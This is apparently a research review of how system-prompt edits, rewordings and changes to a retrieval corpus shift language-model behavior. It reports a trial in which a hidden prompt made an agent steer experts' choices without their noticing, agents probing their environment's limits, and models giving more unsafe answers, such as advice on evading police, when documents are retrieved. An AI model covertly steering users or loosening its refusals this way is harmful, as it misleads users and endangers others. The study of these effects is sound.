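| Advice | Offer suggestions | 20% of replies | No mention | 8% of replies |
| Praise | Do not overdo it | 84% of replies | Do not validate automatically | 52% of replies |
| Challenging the user | No mention | 1.1% of replies | Ask gently challenging questions | 1.2% of replies |
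| Several questions at once | Ask one at a time | 39% of replies | No such rule | 42% of replies |

The instruction to challenge users had no visible effect, and more than half of the participants in the second study never received a challenge. Nepal and colleagues conclude that the chatbot followed only rules that someone could check by counting, but it broke one such rule, the limit of one question at a time, in about 40% of replies. Rules that are easy to check can therefore still fail, although their failures are easier to notice.

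The two studies also had different participants, first students and then a national sample, which could explain part of the fall in praise or advice. This difference is less likely to explain the results on challenges, which were rare in both groups. The two human coders often disagreed about what counted as a challenge, but even a generous definition would probably leave the rate low. Adherence to the two-sentence limit also weakened within sessions, from 82% of replies early on to 62% after the fifteenth turn.

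A behavior that the prompt's author did not intend to change may matter more than the intended changes. The chatbot asked participants to settle on a choice 4.8 times per person under the first prompt and 10.1 times under the second. The researchers link the increase to shorter, faster exchanges. In the second study, people who received more of these demands reported more doubt about their careers afterward, even after adjusting for their earlier doubt. The demands may not have caused the doubt, because the chatbot asked again when people hesitated, and hesitant people may have become more doubtful anyway.

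### Favoring one defensible answer

A system prompt can also change what a model recommends when more than one answer is reasonable, as the replay of Grok's old prompts showed for political questions. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomized trial that Anthropic published in October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin measured the effect on people who work with such a model. They asked 50 experts in causal analysis to evaluate a program with the help of an AI agent and recommend whether to continue it. The agent was Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, and the program offered advice to farms in a fictional cooperative, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

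The experts had to make four analytical decisions, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. For each decision, a hidden system prompt told the agent to favor one option, chosen by coin flip. The prompt also told the agent to stay honest and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The experts chose the favored option 86% of the time, so they were about 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favored it than when the agent favored the alternative.

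The agent also had a randomly assigned preference on the final recommendation. This made the favored recommendation 17 percentage points more likely, which could be due to chance in a trial of this size (*p* = 0.069). But the assigned preferences together predicted 82% of the final recommendations, while always guessing the more common one would have predicted 61%. The researchers had not planned this second analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the result on the four decisions. They registered their main analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

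Checking the agent's answers for errors would not have revealed the hidden instruction, because both options were defensible. Reading the participants' explanations would not have helped much either. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any of their answers, while 77% repeated its arguments. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, points out that the task had low stakes and little to do with values, and suggests that people are harder to influence on matters they care about, which the trial does not rule out.

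The size of an effect can also depend on which part of the output a tester measures. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) added a stated belief to the prompts of two coding agents that analyzed social science data. One agent's numerical estimates barely changed, but its written conclusions almost always supported the belief, so a test that compared only the estimates would have missed the change. The other agent's share of positive and statistically significant results fell from 15.8% to 5.0%, although the prompt encouraged the opposite.

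### Why edits interact

Most of these experiments changed one priority at a time, but a deployed prompt contains many instructions, and the effect of a new instruction depends on the others. Suppose a coding agent passes 90% of its tests, and still passes 90% if its developer adds either a rule to explain every step or a three-line limit on answers. With both rules, it passes 78%. Neither rule lowers the score alone, so the 12-point loss comes from their interaction. Removing either rule would restore the old score, so a developer running an ablation could attribute the loss to whichever rule they removed first.

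Mason (2026), in *Arbiter*, found a similar pair of rules in the prompt of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. One required a one-sentence explanation before every tool call, and the other required fewer than three lines of output and prohibited mechanical narration of tool use. An agent that needs several tool calls cannot follow both.

Mason also divided a February 2026 version of Claude Code's prompt into 56 blocks and looked for conflicts between them. That many blocks form 1,540 pairs, and each new block would add at least 56 more. Mason used filters to select 100 to 200 relevant pairs and found 21 problems:

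- Four were direct contradictions. A general section told the agent to "ALWAYS" use a task-list tool called TodoWrite, while instructions for saving code changes and submitting them for review told it "NEVER" to use the tool.
- Thirteen were rules repeated in two or three places with slightly different wording, such as the rule to read a file before editing it. If someone later edits only one copy, the copies may contradict each other.
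- Two were unclear priorities, such as general advice to run steps in parallel beside a procedure with a fixed order.
- Two were hidden dependencies. In planning mode, for example, the agent could not use its file-editing tools, and a separate rule also prohibited the obvious workaround of editing files through the command line.

According to Mason, a simple program that compares the scope and wording of rules could have found 20 of the 21 without a language model. These results come from an old prompt, most of which Anthropic has since removed.

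Mason also asked up to ten language models in turn to read each of three companies' prompts and report anything interesting. This produced 152 findings and cost 27 cents. The count is weak evidence of how many real problems exist, because Mason did not record a human verdict on each finding. Agreement between models could not confirm the findings either, because each model was told not to repeat earlier ones. Even a real contradiction in a prompt may have no effect if the model using it consistently follows the more sensible rule.

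The career chatbot provides some evidence of how competing instructions affect behavior. It departed most from its instructions in an activity that required participants to produce three steps with four details each, while the prompt limited replies to two sentences. The chatbot often packed several questions into one message and demanded a decision at the same time. Gupta and Tanwisuth also found that adding a default for uncertain cases did not always strengthen the behavior a prompt asked for, and that its effect depended on the prompt's main priority. Adding a sentence that leaves one product's behavior unchanged can therefore still change another's.

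## Does rewording a prompt matter when the meaning stays the same?

Operators sometimes reword a prompt without meaning to change the model's behavior, for example by shortening a sentence, turning a list into a paragraph or replacing "do not" with "avoid". If the model's answers change anyway, researchers call this prompt sensitivity. They disagree about how strong it is, with some experiments finding swings of tens of percentage points and others almost none. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how researchers score answers and whether they separate the effect of wording from run-to-run variation.

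### Large effects from formatting in 2023

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested models of that time on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. They kept the words of each prompt and changed only its format, such as the capitalization of labels like "Passage" and "Answer", the punctuation after them, or the numbering of the options. With ten random formats per task, the median gap in accuracy between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points. The largest gap was 76 points, with LLaMA-2-13B.

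The effect persisted in larger models, with more worked examples in the prompt, and after training to follow instructions. A format that helped one model often did not help another, so no single format was best. Changing the format could also reverse which model scored higher. In 14% of cases where either the 13B or the 70B version of LLaMA-2 led by at least two points under one format, the other led by at least two points under a different format.

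### When the scoring creates the difference

Sclar and colleagues got their main results by calculating the probability that the model assigned to each listed option and counting the most probable one as its answer, rather than having the model write one. This method, called log-likelihood scoring, takes little compute, but it depends on the exact words of the options. A model that would have written "a dozen" may give a low probability to "12". Other tests let the model write freely and then search its text for a fixed string, so a correct answer in an unexpected form counts as wrong. In both cases, a new prompt can lower the score without making the answers worse.

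In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem by training two small models from scratch on the same material, one in English and one in a Spanish translation. On a set of science questions, the English model scored 71.6% and the Spanish model 66.3% under log-likelihood scoring. When the models had to write their answers, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%. The English model's lead probably came from the wording of the options, since both models had learned from the same content.

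Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that rigid scoring explains much of the prompt sensitivity that earlier studies reported. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates each. They scored the results once with the traditional rules, where such rules existed, and once with an LLM judge that compared each written answer with the correct one. On the science benchmark ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under log-likelihood scoring. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with half a point under the LLM judge. The ranking of four open models was also more stable under the judge, with the average correlation between rankings from different templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order every time.

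An LLM judge is one remedy, but rules that recognized equivalent expressions gave about equally stable rankings on a benchmark of mathematics problems. *JudgeSense* (2026) found that rewording a judge's own prompt can change its verdicts. In Hua and colleagues' study, however, the judge's verdicts closely matched those of people who checked a sample of the answers.

The same human check reveals a weakness in their argument. People graded the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates, and only 73% of the questions got the same verdict every time. For Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge the figure was 86%, so about seven of the 50 questions were right under some templates and wrong under others. The model's overall accuracy hardly moved because most of these flips canceled out. Hua and colleagues treat these figures as evidence of stability, which is reasonable for comparing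 average scores. An operator has more reason to worry, because a customer gets a wrong answer whenever an answer flips from right to wrong.

A formatting failure can also be real when software reads the answer. Suppose a shop's refund software accepts only the single word "approved", and a reworded prompt makes the model write a polite sentence instead. A person would see no difference in substance, but the software would fail to process the refund.

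### Typos and paraphrases

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) argue that prompt sensitivity is real and persists in newer models. They edited benchmark questions without changing the correct answers and gave the edited questions to two commercial and six open models. For each type of edit, the table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell between the original questions and the most damaging edit of that type, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

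| Type of edit | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, odd spacing, and split, merged or missing words | 6.49 | 9.32 | 7.49 |
| Spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt | 1.87 | 0.77 | 6.65 |
| Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | 1.56 | 4.75 | 1.88 |
| Paraphrases | 0.38 | 5.66 | 0.88 |

A finding about one model's sensitivity to paraphrasing may not apply to another. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 17 times as much accuracy to errors in the words as to paraphrasing, while GPT-5 lost several points to both. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which probably hurt its results, and newer models have superseded both.

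The typo row has little bearing on prompt edits. In the standard setting, each word had a 50% chance of an error, and so did each character within an affected word. Customers may write carelessly, but no operator would release instructions with that many errors. Paraphrasing is much closer to how people edit prompts.

Romanou and colleagues also estimate how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the prompt. Their formula splits the total variance into two parts:

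Var(*Y*) = Var*ᴅ*(E*ᴘ*[*Y* | *D*]) + E*ᴅ*[Var*ᴘ*(*Y* | *D*)]

*Y* is 1 if an answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, *D* is the test item, and *P* is the version of the prompt. The first term measures how much the items differ in their success rate across all versions. The second measures how much the results for a single item vary between versions. If a model with 50% accuracy gets the same half of the items right in every version, the first term is 0.25 and the second is 0. If it gets every item right in half of the versions, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.25. In the experiment, the second term made up roughly half of the variance for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones.

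These shares overstate the effect of wording because each model answered each version only once. If a model answers every item correctly 90% of the time regardless of wording, its total variance is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09, and the formula would attribute all of it to the prompt. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of wording from random variation between runs, and they call their prompt term an upper bound.

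The error could be large. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses a similar formula, in which the second term measures the variation across repeated answers to an unchanged question. When Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions, this run-to-run variation was typically larger than the variation from the choice of questions. Romanou and colleagues ran Claude at temperature 0, which reduces run-to-run variation but may not remove it.

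Run-to-run variation is a weaker explanation for the average losses in the table, because random flips in both directions would mostly cancel out. But the table uses the most damaging edit on each benchmark, so its losses are larger than a typical edit would cause. In a separate test on Claude, three of the most harmful word-level edits lowered scores by 2.79 points on average. Letting the model reason before answering reduced this loss only to 2.38 points.

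### Counting only the worst wording

Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent figures in *The Wording Effect*. They used one language model to reword 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, and a second to discard versions that no longer had the same answer. Eight open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters then answered each version once. Phi-4 solved 93.4% of the grade-school mathematics problems in their original wording, 99.2% in at least one wording, and only 38.2% in every wording.

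The drop from 93.4% to 38.2% does not mean that a typical rewording costs 55 points. A problem counts as failed if the model gets even one version wrong, so the score can only fall as researchers add versions. Suppose each of 20 wordings has an independent 2% chance of failure. The share of problems that fail at least once is then

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

A third of the problems fail on at least one wording, although the model scores 98% on any single wording. With five wordings, 10% of the problems would fail, and with 50, 64% would. Two studies can therefore report very different worst-case scores for the same model simply because one used more wordings.

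Phi-4 failed at least one rewording of 59% of the problems it had solved in the original wording. The experiment averaged 20 wordings per problem overall, and with that many, an independent failure rate of about 4.4% per wording would be enough to produce this result. The true rate is probably higher, because failures tend to cluster on certain problems and certain kinds of rewording, and a problem with many failures still counts only once.

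Some of the effect is clearly not due to chance. Thakur and colleagues compared 32 kinds of rewording across all eight models. Breaking a problem into a series of smaller questions turned 48.9% of correct answers into wrong ones, while adding whitespace did so for 11.7%. Run-to-run variation would affect both kinds about equally. The most damaging kinds were also largely the same across models, with an average correlation of 0.77 between the models' damage rankings.

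It is less certain that the meaning always stayed the same. In one of the paper's examples, a problem about the total thickness of four books was reworded as a string of questions, and Phi-4 replied that it did not have enough information. The paper prints a shortened version of the rewording, which contains none of the thicknesses. If the full version also left them out, Phi-4 was right. No human checked the models that validated the wordings and judged the answers. With other models in these roles, the average share of problems that went from right to wrong fell from 45.9% to between 34.0% and 36.2%.

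A worst-case score is still useful for a rule that must hold however a customer phrases a request, such as a ban on revealing other people's orders. But an operator who replaces one prompt with another needs to know how behavior differs between the two, and the lowest score across twenty wordings doesn't measure that.

### Rewording an instruction

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, avoid most of these problems. They asked models to answer 100 simple questions in an exact number of words and expressed this requirement in several ways. A program counted the words, so an unusual phrasing could not mislead the scoring, and each model answered every version three times. These are the results for eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5:

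| Instruction | Answers with the exact number of words |
|---|---|
| "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words." | 50.1% |
| "Answer using exactly N words." | 49.5% |
| "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words." | 46.9% |
| "Do not use more or fewer than N words." | 39.0% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N." | 28.9% |

When the researchers reran the plain instruction for another part of the study, compliance was 49.2%, almost the same as before. Run-to-run variation therefore cannot explain a 20-point drop. Human readers broadly agreed on what the instructions required, so ambiguity is not a good explanation either.

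The results do not support a simple rule against negative words in instructions. The version with "do not fail" did as well as the plain one. In a further test with nine models, a positive sentence with the number at the end lowered compliance from 54.9% to 36.7%, close to the 33.8% for the worst "avoid" version. The effects also differed between models. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first with the plain instruction and fifth with "Use no word count except N."

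Exact word counts probably make models look more sensitive than they are on other tasks. The models succeeded about half the time, so their scores had plenty of room to move, and GPT-5.5 ran without reasoning. A model that nearly always succeeds has less room to change. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models on more than a thousand questions from a law school admission test with no prompt, an expert persona or a restricted answer format. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, both now old, stayed between 97% and 99%, and the conditions were statistically equivalent to within two points.

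Wording can matter more in creative tasks because they have no single correct answer. *AlienBench* (2026) asked models to imagine a creature from another planet and scored how far its structure departed from familiar life. Across six wordings of the request, Claude Opus 5.5's average score ranged from 3.80 to 6.57 and GPT-6 Astra's from 2.13 to 5.07. The average for each reworded prompt comes from only ten responses, so chance contributed to the spread. But the wording that gave Claude its highest score, which began "Picture an organism", also raised the scores of GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

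The wordings in *AlienBench* are also not perfect synonyms. One mentions that the creature "evolved" on its planet, which may steer a model toward natural selection. *When Stability Fails* (2026) reports a similar problem with two prompts that asked for a ranked list of 20 genes from the same data. Each prompt produced very stable lists over repeated runs, but for some models the two prompts' lists had few genes in common. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, and the paper acknowledges that this may have changed what they asked for. An editor can easily make such a change by accident while believing the meaning is the same.

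### What carries over to system prompts

Most of this research rewords questions. Rewording one question affects one test item, and gains on some items can offset losses on others. A reworded system prompt applies to every conversation, so it can shift all the answers in the same direction. The templates of Hua and colleagues are closer to a system prompt, since each applied to a whole benchmark, and average accuracy barely changed. The word-count instructions also applied to every question, but average compliance fell by up to 20 points in the first experiment. A likely reason is that the templates surrounded a question whose correct answer was fixed, while Zhan and colleagues reworded the rule whose compliance they measured.

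A few studies reworded system prompts. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to label work tasks as exposed or not exposed to automation. Three rewordings of the system prompt kept every threshold and rule but changed the sentences and the order of sections. The resulting labels matched the originals on 88.7%, 87.0% and 84.3% of 1,000 tasks. Some of the disagreement was run-to-run variation, and most of it was between neighboring levels of exposure. In *KairosAgent* (2026), a system that analyzes data over time, rewording the policy on tool use changed accuracy by +0.17, −1.95 and +1.71 points in three subject areas.

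Small changes in the main results can hide a large change in a rarer behavior. *Read and Ignore* (2026) reworded the prompts of AI agents that could choose their own activities. In 80 test runs with two small models, the main behaviors recurred under every wording, including how much the agents explored and whether they produced documents. But one model's attempts to probe the limits of its environment fell from about three per run to almost none.

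Changes in meaning usually have larger effects than changes in wording. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) studied how often five models abandoned a correct answer under pressure. Results varied 2.1 times as much between kinds of pressure as between wordings of the same kind. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) used language-model agents in place of people in behavioral experiments. Rewording the agents' instructions moved their scores by 1.3 to 13.3 points, while changing the agents' design moved them by 3.2 to 24.4 points. The design had the larger effect in all four comparisons, but in one the gap was small (3.2 points against 2.4).

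Sometimes rewording has no detectable effect. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) gave four models 262 dilemmas. One involved a watercolor and a dog in a waterproof coat, both out in the rain. Rewording the dilemmas did not reliably change how often the models put the living subject first, even with four answers to each version.

### Comparing an edit with a neutral rewording

If any edit can change some answers, an operator who adds a rule and sees changes cannot assume that the rule caused them. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, found this problem in studies of bias. DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers to 919 medical questions when they switched the patient's gender, and 14.1% when they only paraphrased one sentence. Without the paraphrase result, the gender result would look like evidence that the model was especially sensitive to gender.

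Yang and colleagues reanalyzed an earlier medical study, comparing edits to patients' gender and writing style with repeated runs of the unchanged prompt on two Llama models. In 14 of 24 comparisons, the edit changed the answers more than run-to-run variation did. But in 12 of those 14, its effect was not detectably larger than that of a paraphrase that changed about the same share of the text. So paraphrasing probably changed the answers more than chance would, and most of the gender and style edits added little to that. On one type of question, the share of changed answers also rose with the amount of rewording, from 6% when paraphrases changed 5% of the tokens to 14% when they changed 60%.

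The same comparison could work for a system prompt. Suppose a shop adds a refund rule and 10% of its test cases flip. It could then test a third version of the prompt that rewords a similar amount of text without adding the rule. If about 10% of cases flip this time too, the rule's content may have had little to do with the number of flips, although it could still have changed which cases flipped or in which direction. The comparison can help explain the flips, but they matter whatever the cause because customers receive the new answers.

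## How does a changed document collection change the answers?

A new document, unlike a new system prompt, is irrelevant to most questions, so most answers stay the same after an update. But if the update changes which passages the search returns, an answer can become wrong even though every correct document is still in the corpus.

### From documents to an answer

Most systems prepare their documents in advance and search them when a question arrives. Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026), in *When Knowledge Changes*, describe the standard procedure:

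1. Software splits each document into short passages, called chunks.
2. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. When a question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector too.
4. The software scores every chunk by its similarity to the question and keeps the *k* chunks with the highest scores.
5. It inserts these passages into the prompt, and the language model writes an answer from the question and the passages.

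A common similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|)

Here *q* is the question's vector and *d* is the chunk's vector. The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows.

Suppose the online shop's assistant keeps the top three passages (*k* = 3), and a colleague adds a page about holiday delivery delays. For the customer whose order never arrived, the ranking changes as follows:

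| Passage | Score | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop refunds lost orders | 0.82 | 1 | 1 |
| Holiday delivery delays (new) | 0.81 | – | 2 |
| How to report a missing parcel | 0.80 | 2 | 3 |
| Exception: outside sellers handle their own refunds | 0.79 | 3 | 4 |

The exception now ranks fourth, so the model never receives it. The assistant used to send customers who bought from an outside seller to that seller. Now it promises them a refund that the shop does not owe, although nobody removed or edited a correct document.

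Deleting a page makes room in the search results for the next-ranked passage, which may be helpful or misleading. A new splitting rule changes what each chunk contains. If the refund rule and its exception had been in one chunk, the search would have returned both or neither. A new embedding model recalculates every score, so the ranking can change for any question even if the documents stay the same.

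With cosine scores, a new document can push old ones down the ranking but cannot change their order relative to each other. BM25, an older method that matches words and gives rare words more weight, can reorder old documents because new ones change how rare each word is, which changes the old documents' scores. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), a test for AI agents that research questions through repeated searches, compared both methods after expanding its corpus tenfold with general web pages. BM25 found relevant documents more reliably than before, while search with embeddings got worse. The accuracy of one agent that used embeddings fell from 10.36% to 7.11%.

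### When the collection grows

Ning and Li (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, measured how a larger corpus changes individual answers. They took 400 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and gave each one to DeepSeek V4 Flash with the top eight passages from a collection of web pages. The search covered one part of the collection in one condition and all seven parts in another. The model, the prompt and the number of passages stayed the same. The model answered each question twice per condition, and another language model, which was not told which corpus the answers came from, judged which ones meant the same thing.

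Two answers from the same corpus agreed 89.1% of the time, and two answers from different corpora agreed 78.9% of the time. The difference, about 10 percentage points, is the change beyond run-to-run variation. Accuracy, measured by exact match with a reference answer, fell by only 1.5 points. Of 800 pairs of answers, 46 went from a match to a mismatch and 34 went the other way. Another 155 went from one mismatched answer to a different one, which cannot affect the score at all. (Some of these answers may have been right, since exact match rejects a correct answer with extra words.)

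On 40 of the 400 questions, the model gave one answer both times with the small corpus and another both times with the large one. For example, when asked about Darth Vader's Star Destroyer, it named the Devastator with the small corpus and the Executor, a different ship, with the large one. Some changes were improvements. The model could not name the actor who played Jill Bigelow in *Line of Duty* until the larger corpus supplied the right name. Based on how often repeated answers disagreed, chance would account for at most about 11 of the 40 changes on average.

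The two searches shared only 1.19 of their eight passages on average, and for more than a quarter of the questions they shared none. Most answers still kept their meaning. A likely reason is that the model had learned many of the answers in training, since it scored slightly higher with no passages (17.6%) than with the full corpus (15.1%). A shop's assistant has to get the shop's refund policy from the passages, so changing them could affect its answers more.

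The effect also varied with the questions. On 200 trivia questions, the change beyond run-to-run variation was 2.1 points, while on 100 of the original questions with a larger DeepSeek model it was 8.75 points. Accuracy rose slightly in both cases. Ning and Li added documents to the corpus in only one order, so their figures cannot be used to predict the effect of adding other documents.

Other experiments measured displacement directly by keeping the right document in the corpus and adding irrelevant ones. In *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026), the passage containing the answer ranked first for 69% of questions when the pool held 10 passages, but for only 27% when it held 2,489. The share of questions with that passage in the top ten fell from 100% to 55%, though the 100% was guaranteed with only ten passages in the pool.

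Lost passages lead to worse answers. *M-RAG* (2026) expanded the search from only the correct document to a full corpus, keeping the model and the amount of retrieved text the same. A standard system's F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, fell from 0.131 to 0.072. The score of a system with a different kind of index fell less, from 0.151 to 0.134.

The effect of adding documents also depends on the embedding model. *FormBench* (2026) tested ten models on patents for chemical and other formulations, increasing the number of irrelevant passages from about 23,000 to 749,000. Ranking quality dropped by 31% for a model the researchers had fine-tuned on such text, and by 82% for one commercial model.

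These tests were unlikely to show a benefit from a larger corpus, because the corpus already contained the right document and only noise was added. Real additions may contain answers that were missing before. In *Less LLM, More Documents* (2025), larger corpora generally raised accuracy, mainly because the search found relevant evidence more often.

Updating a corpus also does not necessarily remove the evidence for old questions. *Still Fresh?* (2026) checked 203 programming questions against a later snapshot of the software documentation that answered them, and 202 still had supporting documents. In many cases the relevant functions had moved to another project whose documentation was also in the corpus. This count does not measure whether a particular search would still have put those documents in its top results.

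### Changing the index but not the documents

Splitting the same documents differently can change how often an assistant declines to answer. An engineer may consider re-splitting the documents or replacing the embedding model to be maintenance, since neither changes any facts. *Adaptive Chunking* (2026) tested 99 questions with different splitting rules and the same search settings and language model. A method that chose a splitting rule for each document retrieved complete information for 68% of the questions, compared with 58% for a common default rule. The system answered 65 questions instead of 49, because it less often replied that the documents did not contain the answer.

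Kim and colleagues tested many such changes on five sets of questions, four about financial documents and one about invented people and places. From each set, they selected 300 questions that the system answered correctly with its documents and could not answer without them. After each change, they used a language model to check whether the evidence for the answer was still intact. The answer should have stayed the same if the evidence was intact and changed if it was not. The table shows how often the system broke this rule.

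| Change | Violations, lowest to highest of the five sets |
|---|---|
| Merge neighboring chunks | 2.3% to 8.1% |
| Split each chunk in two | 5.0% to 14.7% |
| Shift chunk boundaries by half a chunk | 7.3% to 11.0% |
| Replace a small embedding model with a larger one | 0.0% to 13.6% |
| Retrieve three passages instead of one | 2.1% to 9.3% |
| Insert statements that contradict the documents | 11.5% to 27.6% |

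The larger embedding model came from the same company and would normally count as an upgrade, but it caused violations in 13.6% of cases on one set of financial questions and in none on another. An operator therefore cannot assume that a result from one collection holds for another.

These figures probably overstate the effect of re-indexing on a typical assistant. The system normally retrieved only one passage, so any change at the top of the ranking replaced all of its evidence. The smallest figures may also include run-to-run variation. Each question had to pass ten trials before the experiment, but a question that fails 5% of the time still has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of passing all ten.

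Rebuilding an index can also have legal consequences. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) points out that a changed corpus can alter a product's behavior with no visible change to its code. In fields such as clinical research, a significant shift may require a new assessment or a notice to the regulator.

### Passages that compete with the right one

The right passage can reach the model and still lose influence to its neighbors. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, gave models a question with one irrelevant passage and told them to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage did not contain the answer. They defined the passage's distracting effect as

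DE = 1 − *p*(NO-RESPONSE)

The model almost always answers when given a passage with a score near 1. When seven models received the correct passage together with a distracting one, distracting passages with scores above 0.8 lowered accuracy by 5.9 to 11.5 percentage points, and those with scores below 0.2 lowered it by 0.5 to 5.4 points. In one case the distracting passage mentioned, as a popular misconception, that the song "On the Road Again" first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. A small model gave that film as the answer, although the correct passage named *Honeysuckle Rose*.

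Better search can make this problem worse. Many systems use a reranker, a second model that re-sorts the best results. Amiraz and colleagues found that the irrelevant passages near the top were more distracting after reranking, probably because a passage that misleads the search also tends to mislead the language model. Adding a reranker may therefore bring up the right passage more often but surround it with passages that are more misleading. The models in this experiment date from 2024, and newer ones may be less affected by irrelevant passages.

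A document can also contradict what the model learned in training. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) altered facts in documents and asked six models 1,294 questions about them. When a model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. When the document was right and the model's own answer was wrong, both followed the document about 90% of the time. Changing a document therefore often changed the answer, even when the change introduced an error.

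The model was more likely to repeat a small error in a document than an absurd one. The correct document gave a drug's maximum daily dose as 30 mg, while GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. When the researchers changed the document's figure to 45 mg, the model answered 45 mg, but when they changed it to 300 mg, the model answered 20 mg again. A plausible typing error in a price or deadline is therefore more likely to reach customers than an obvious one.

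Companies often create contradictions by publishing a new policy and leaving the old one online. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem with questions about facts that had changed on Wikipedia. In the prompt, the researchers gave the model the current date and the date of each passage, and told it to prefer recent information. The table shows the results with one current passage and two unhelpful ones, and with an outdated passage added to those three.

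| Model | Correct answers | False or misleading answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% → 80.8% | 4.3% → 14.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% → 68.5% | 4.9% → 19.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.2% → 53.7% | 4.1% → 19.9% |

Unhelpful passages lowered accuracy far less than outdated ones. With six unhelpful passages instead of two, and no outdated passage, Llama 3.1 70B still answered 92.6% of questions correctly. The outdated passages came from earlier versions of the same articles and closely resembled the current passages, which probably made them harder to reject than an old press release or forum post. But two versions of a company's refund policy are likely to be just as similar.

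Filtering out old pages can also remove current information. The search engine in the study returned an outdated article in its top five results for 88% of questions. After the researchers lowered the scores of older pages, this fell to 50%, but the share of questions with a current article in the top five also fell, from 87% to 70%. A page's date is an imperfect guide because an old page may still be correct.

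### Length and order

Retrieving more passages would have included the exception in the refund example, which ranked fourth. But a longer context can lower answer quality. In *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering*, Bennani (2026) found that quality declined beyond about 2,500 tokens of retrieved text with a small Mistral model. The best length depended on the measure, since scores for meaning peaked with short contexts and exact match with the reference answer peaked with longer ones.

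A passage's influence also depends on its position. *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes an effect called "lost in the middle", in which a relevant passage may have less influence when it appears among many others. A new document can therefore affect an answer without replacing any of the retrieved passages, by moving them to different positions.

Ouyang and colleagues tested the effect of passage order alone, using one current passage, one outdated passage and five unhelpful ones. Llama 3.1 70B answered 86.2% of questions correctly when the newest passage came first and 73.2% when the oldest came first. Qwen 2.5 7B did better with the oldest first, answering 60.4% correctly, compared with 37.9% when the newest came first. Sorting passages by date could therefore improve one model's answers and make another's worse.

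### Does retrieval change conduct as well as facts?

Retrieved passages can also affect whether a model answers at all. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that models of the time were less likely to decline to answer when given passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, but GPT-4o's fell only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Many of the additional answers were correct, but when the passages lacked the necessary information, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

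More seriously, harmless documents might make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five paragraphs from Wikipedia. Eight models behaved markedly differently with the paragraphs, mostly by giving unsafe answers more often. The table shows the share of unsafe answers for four of the models, all now old.

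| Model | No documents | Harmless documents | Documents with unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Only 5.3% of the retrieved sets contained unsafe content, so most of the additional unsafe answers occurred when the retrieved documents were harmless. In some cases the model put harmless information to harmful use, such as turning a text about police tracking vehicles by GPS into advice on evading pursuit. In others it added dangerous details from its training, despite instructions to use only the documents. Gemma 7B's low figures are misleading because it also refused 22% of harmless questions in a separate test.

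The prompts with documents also contained an instruction to answer from them, which may have made the models more compliant. The documents seem to have contributed too, because unsafe answers tended to increase with the number of documents. An assistant that already uses retrieval has such an instruction before and after an update, so to predict the update's effect, an operator needs to compare one set of documents with another.

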